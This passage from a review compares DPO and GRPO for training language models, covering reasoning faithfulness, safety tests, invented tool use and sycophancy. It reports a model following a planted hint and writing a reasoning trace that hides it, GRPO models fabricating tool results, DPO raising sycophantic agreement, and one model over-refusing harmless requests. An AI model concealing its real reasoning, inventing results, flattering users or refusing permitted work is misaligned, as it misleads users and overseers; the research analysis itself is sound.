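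This result may not extend from a chat model to reasoning models, since the prompts asked for some reasoning but not for a separate trace. Length also affects DPO in a way it doesn't affect GRPO. Suppose training separates the chosen and rejected responses by an average of 0.005 in log-probability per token, with β at 0.1. For solutions of 500 tokens, the scaled margin is 0.25, and the pair's weight in the next update is 0.44, down only slightly from the initial 0.5. For traces of 10,000 tokens, the margin is 5 and the weight is below 0.01, so the model has almost stopped learning from the pair. Updating the reference model resets the margin, and averaging over tokens avoids the problem, but a developer would have to tune these choices again for long traces.

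Lanchantin and colleagues also measured how training on each kind of task affected performance on the other. They tested only online DPO, and GRPO may have the same side effects. In this table, GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval responses.

| Online DPO on | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| General requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
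| General requests, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Maths, then general requests | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on general requests with a reward model lowered MATH500 scores by 12.4 points, and a model that had already improved at maths lost all of its gains. Mixing general and maths prompts kept almost the full improvement on both tests. DeepSeek also mixed them in R1's last stage.

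### The quality of the reasoning

A model can reach the right answer and still give a poor account of how it got there. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K problems with each method. For DPO, they made three passes over about 1,200 preference pairs from a public dataset. For GRPO, they made one pass over a similar number of problems, generating four responses to each and rewarding format, correct answers and numerical consistency.

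One model judged whether each reasoning trace logically implied the reference explanation, and a larger model rated the trace for coherence and correctness. At 14 billion parameters, the GRPO model's traces scored higher than the DPO model's on both the entailment test (0.491 against 0.314) and the rating (0.748 against 0.576). Their answers were almost equally accurate, at 75.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for DPO, a difference of three questions out of 200.

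These results are better evidence of how well the models explain a solution than of an advantage in faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a wrong hint in the prompt, then produced a persuasive argument that didn't mention the hint. Such an argument could score well on coherence. Neither of their tests would detect the omission, because neither changes the prompt to see whether the answer depends on something missing from the trace.

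The smaller models' results raise doubts about the training itself. Accuracy at 7 billion parameters was 72.0% with GRPO and 43.5% with DPO, but at 3 billion it was 5.5% and 16.5%, lower than at 1.5 billion. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model in *SAPO* scored 37.8% on GSM8K, so a lack of capacity can't explain these figures. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the low scores to their settings, which they kept the same for every size and method. Identical settings can favour whichever method they suit. The comparison also gave GRPO fresh responses and DPO fixed ones, and Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone could account for much of the gap between the two methods.

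### Refusing harmful requests

Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which writes long traces. HarmBench and WildJailbreak measure how often a model produces harmful content on request, and XSTest measures how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lower scores are better on all three. The last column is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. All figures are percentages.

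| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 38.4 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DPO | 31.9 | 34.9 | 2.0 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 30.1 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 23.2 | 23.2 | 1.6 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain | 41.2 | 36.4 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 24.4 | 29.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuning with ThinkSafe | 9.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
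| Chen and colleagues' method | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 80.6 |

(The third method's scores on HarmBench and WildJailbreak are identical to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error.)

GRPO made the model somewhat safer than DPO did, but fine-tuning with ThinkSafe did far better than either. ThinkSafe trains a model on safe responses that the model generated itself, whereas SafeChain's responses came from DeepSeek's distilled 70B model. The comparison is further evidence for training on text close to what the model would write, though STAR-1, with traces from DeepSeek-R1, also did reasonably well. Chen and colleagues' method combines a modified GRPO with fine-tuning on ThinkSafe's safe responses, so the model can still learn from harmful requests when every rollout in a group is unsafe. With plain GRPO, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

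None of these methods lowered the average reasoning score, but the gains are hard to interpret. More than three quarters of DPO's 2.8-point gain came from GPQA, where the score rose from 50.7% to 59.5%, and most of the rest came from AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the model only to refuse harmful requests also raised the GPQA score, to 59.4%. Such training is unlikely to teach graduate-level science, so the original model may have lost marks for something trivial, such as the format of its answers.

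The ranking also changed with the model. On DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, GRPO's average error across the safety tests was 24.7%, against 29.5% for ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO made that average slightly worse. On the distilled 8B model, GRPO substantially reduced harmful responses, but the model then refused 25.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 0.4%, and its reasoning average fell from 67.7% to 63.3%. Chen and colleagues compared DPO only on Qwen3-8B, so it isn't clear whether DPO would have caused the same damage.

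The baselines may not have been at their best either. The appendix lists a weight of 1.0 for GRPO's drift penalty, a thousand times the value DeepSeek used for R1, and a weight of 1.0 for a bonus for varied output. If the plain GRPO runs used these settings, the penalty would have kept the model close to its unsafe starting point, and the bonus could have encouraged it to vary its unsafe responses, one of the faults the paper attributes to GRPO. The paper also doesn't explain how Chen and colleagues made the DPO pairs. The gap of about four points between DPO and GRPO isn't enough to settle which loss is better for safety, but the gap between ThinkSafe and either of them is much larger.

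### Inventing tools

DPO can also repair a fault that reinforcement learning introduced. The tests in *The Reasoning Trap* cover 296 tools and give the model either no tool or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The first two columns give the percentage of responses that invented or misused a tool, and the third gives the reward on ordinary tool tasks.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
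|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without a reasoning trace | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with a reasoning trace | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

GRPO doubled the task reward and made the model invent a tool almost every time it lacked one. Most of the increase appeared only when training required a trace. The model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, so a developer who relied on standard tests would have missed the problem.

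In the DPO pairs, when the tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one made up a result. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it and the rejected one declined to help. The second kind of pair should have kept the model from becoming too cautious. DPO reversed a little over 60% of the increase in invented tool use, but it also reversed almost half of the gain in task reward. The model still invented tool use more often than before any training.

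These figures don't show that DPO is better than reinforcement learning at teaching honesty about tools, because DPO came after GRPO and no GRPO run rewarded the model for admitting that a tool was missing. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiments, a small reward for declining did teach Qwen3-4B to recognise unanswerable maths problems, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning on traces doesn't prevent models from inventing tools either. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model invented a tool 74.3% of the time when it had none, but the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is loose because DeepSeek started from a different Qwen model.

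### Preference training between the other two

Developers can combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order, for both its reasoning models and its ordinary chat models. In such a sequence, preference training is useful if it gives reinforcement learning a better model to start from, even if it doesn't match reinforcement learning on its own.

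The pairs can then come from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 preference set with three parts. The first contains 125,000 "delta learning" pairs, in which the chosen response comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those of 23 open models of different sizes, with their reasoning turned off. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Delta learning is about as inexpensive as preference data can be, because it needs no judge, verifier or sampling from the model being trained.

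The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and the reinforcement learning that followed didn't remove this behavior. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the delta learning pairs alone. The paper's title calls the data neutral, so a developer who only checked the pairs for sycophantic responses might not have anticipated the increase. A stronger model's response differs from a weaker one's in many ways, and the DPO loss can reinforce any of them.

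*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options after each training stage and found no systematic change from either DPO or reinforcement learning.

Results from a sequence like this can't show whether one method could replace another. Each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so a small gain from reinforcement learning might mean that DPO had already produced most of the improvement, or that reinforcement learning would have added little even without DPO. To tell which, researchers would need a run that skipped DPO and used the same compute for more reinforcement learning.

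### A case in which DPO did better

In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) found DPO more reliable than GRPO for adapting a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to statistics. They first fine-tuned the model on statistics and maths, which improved its statistics but weakened its general reasoning. They then tried DPO and GRPO, but applied both to only one of the fine-tuned versions. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, on 287 practice questions for a first-year university statistics exam, and on school science questions (ARC).

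| Model | GSM8K | Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| Then GRPO, first setting | 55.4 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Then GRPO, second setting | 54.0 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| Then GRPO, third setting | 57.2 | 40.1 | 35.3 |
| Then DPO instead | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |

DPO did the least damage but improved the model little. Each question on the statistics test is worth 0.35 points, so every GRPO and DPO run gained only one or two questions. The result that Zeng and Huang emphasise comes from a different fine-tuned version, where DPO raised GSM8K from 54.6% to 59.0% and ARC from 40.6% to 41.8% while keeping the gain in statistics. They didn't try GRPO on that version, and its GSM8K score after DPO was still more than five points below the original Llama model's.

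DPO also had an advantage in its training data. GRPO trained on 2,255 statistics examples and between 1,000 and 4,000 GSM8K problems, all from datasets the model had already seen in fine-tuning. If the model had learned those answers, most groups of rollouts would have been nearly all correct and provided little training signal. DPO used about 4,800 pairs from two other datasets, one for statistics and one for maths. The main text also doesn't specify the reward GRPO used, although the method depends heavily on it.

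Zeng and Huang tried three settings for GRPO and apparently only one for DPO, so a lack of GRPO tuning isn't the whole explanation. DPO may really be easier to use for a small team with a small model and a few thousand preference pairs from a stronger model. Zeng and Huang acknowledge that they tested only one model size and had the resources for only a few repeated runs.

DPO didn't always help, however. Zeng and Huang also built the statistics model from Llama's base version, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. This model scored 33.9% on GSM8K after fine-tuning, but only 27.9% after DPO. When they added general instruction training before the fine-tuning, DPO reduced the score from 36.5% to 27.0%. They suspect the first model didn't understand the prompts well enough to learn what distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The second followed instructions better,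 and they attribute its decline to poorly integrated knowledge of the subject.
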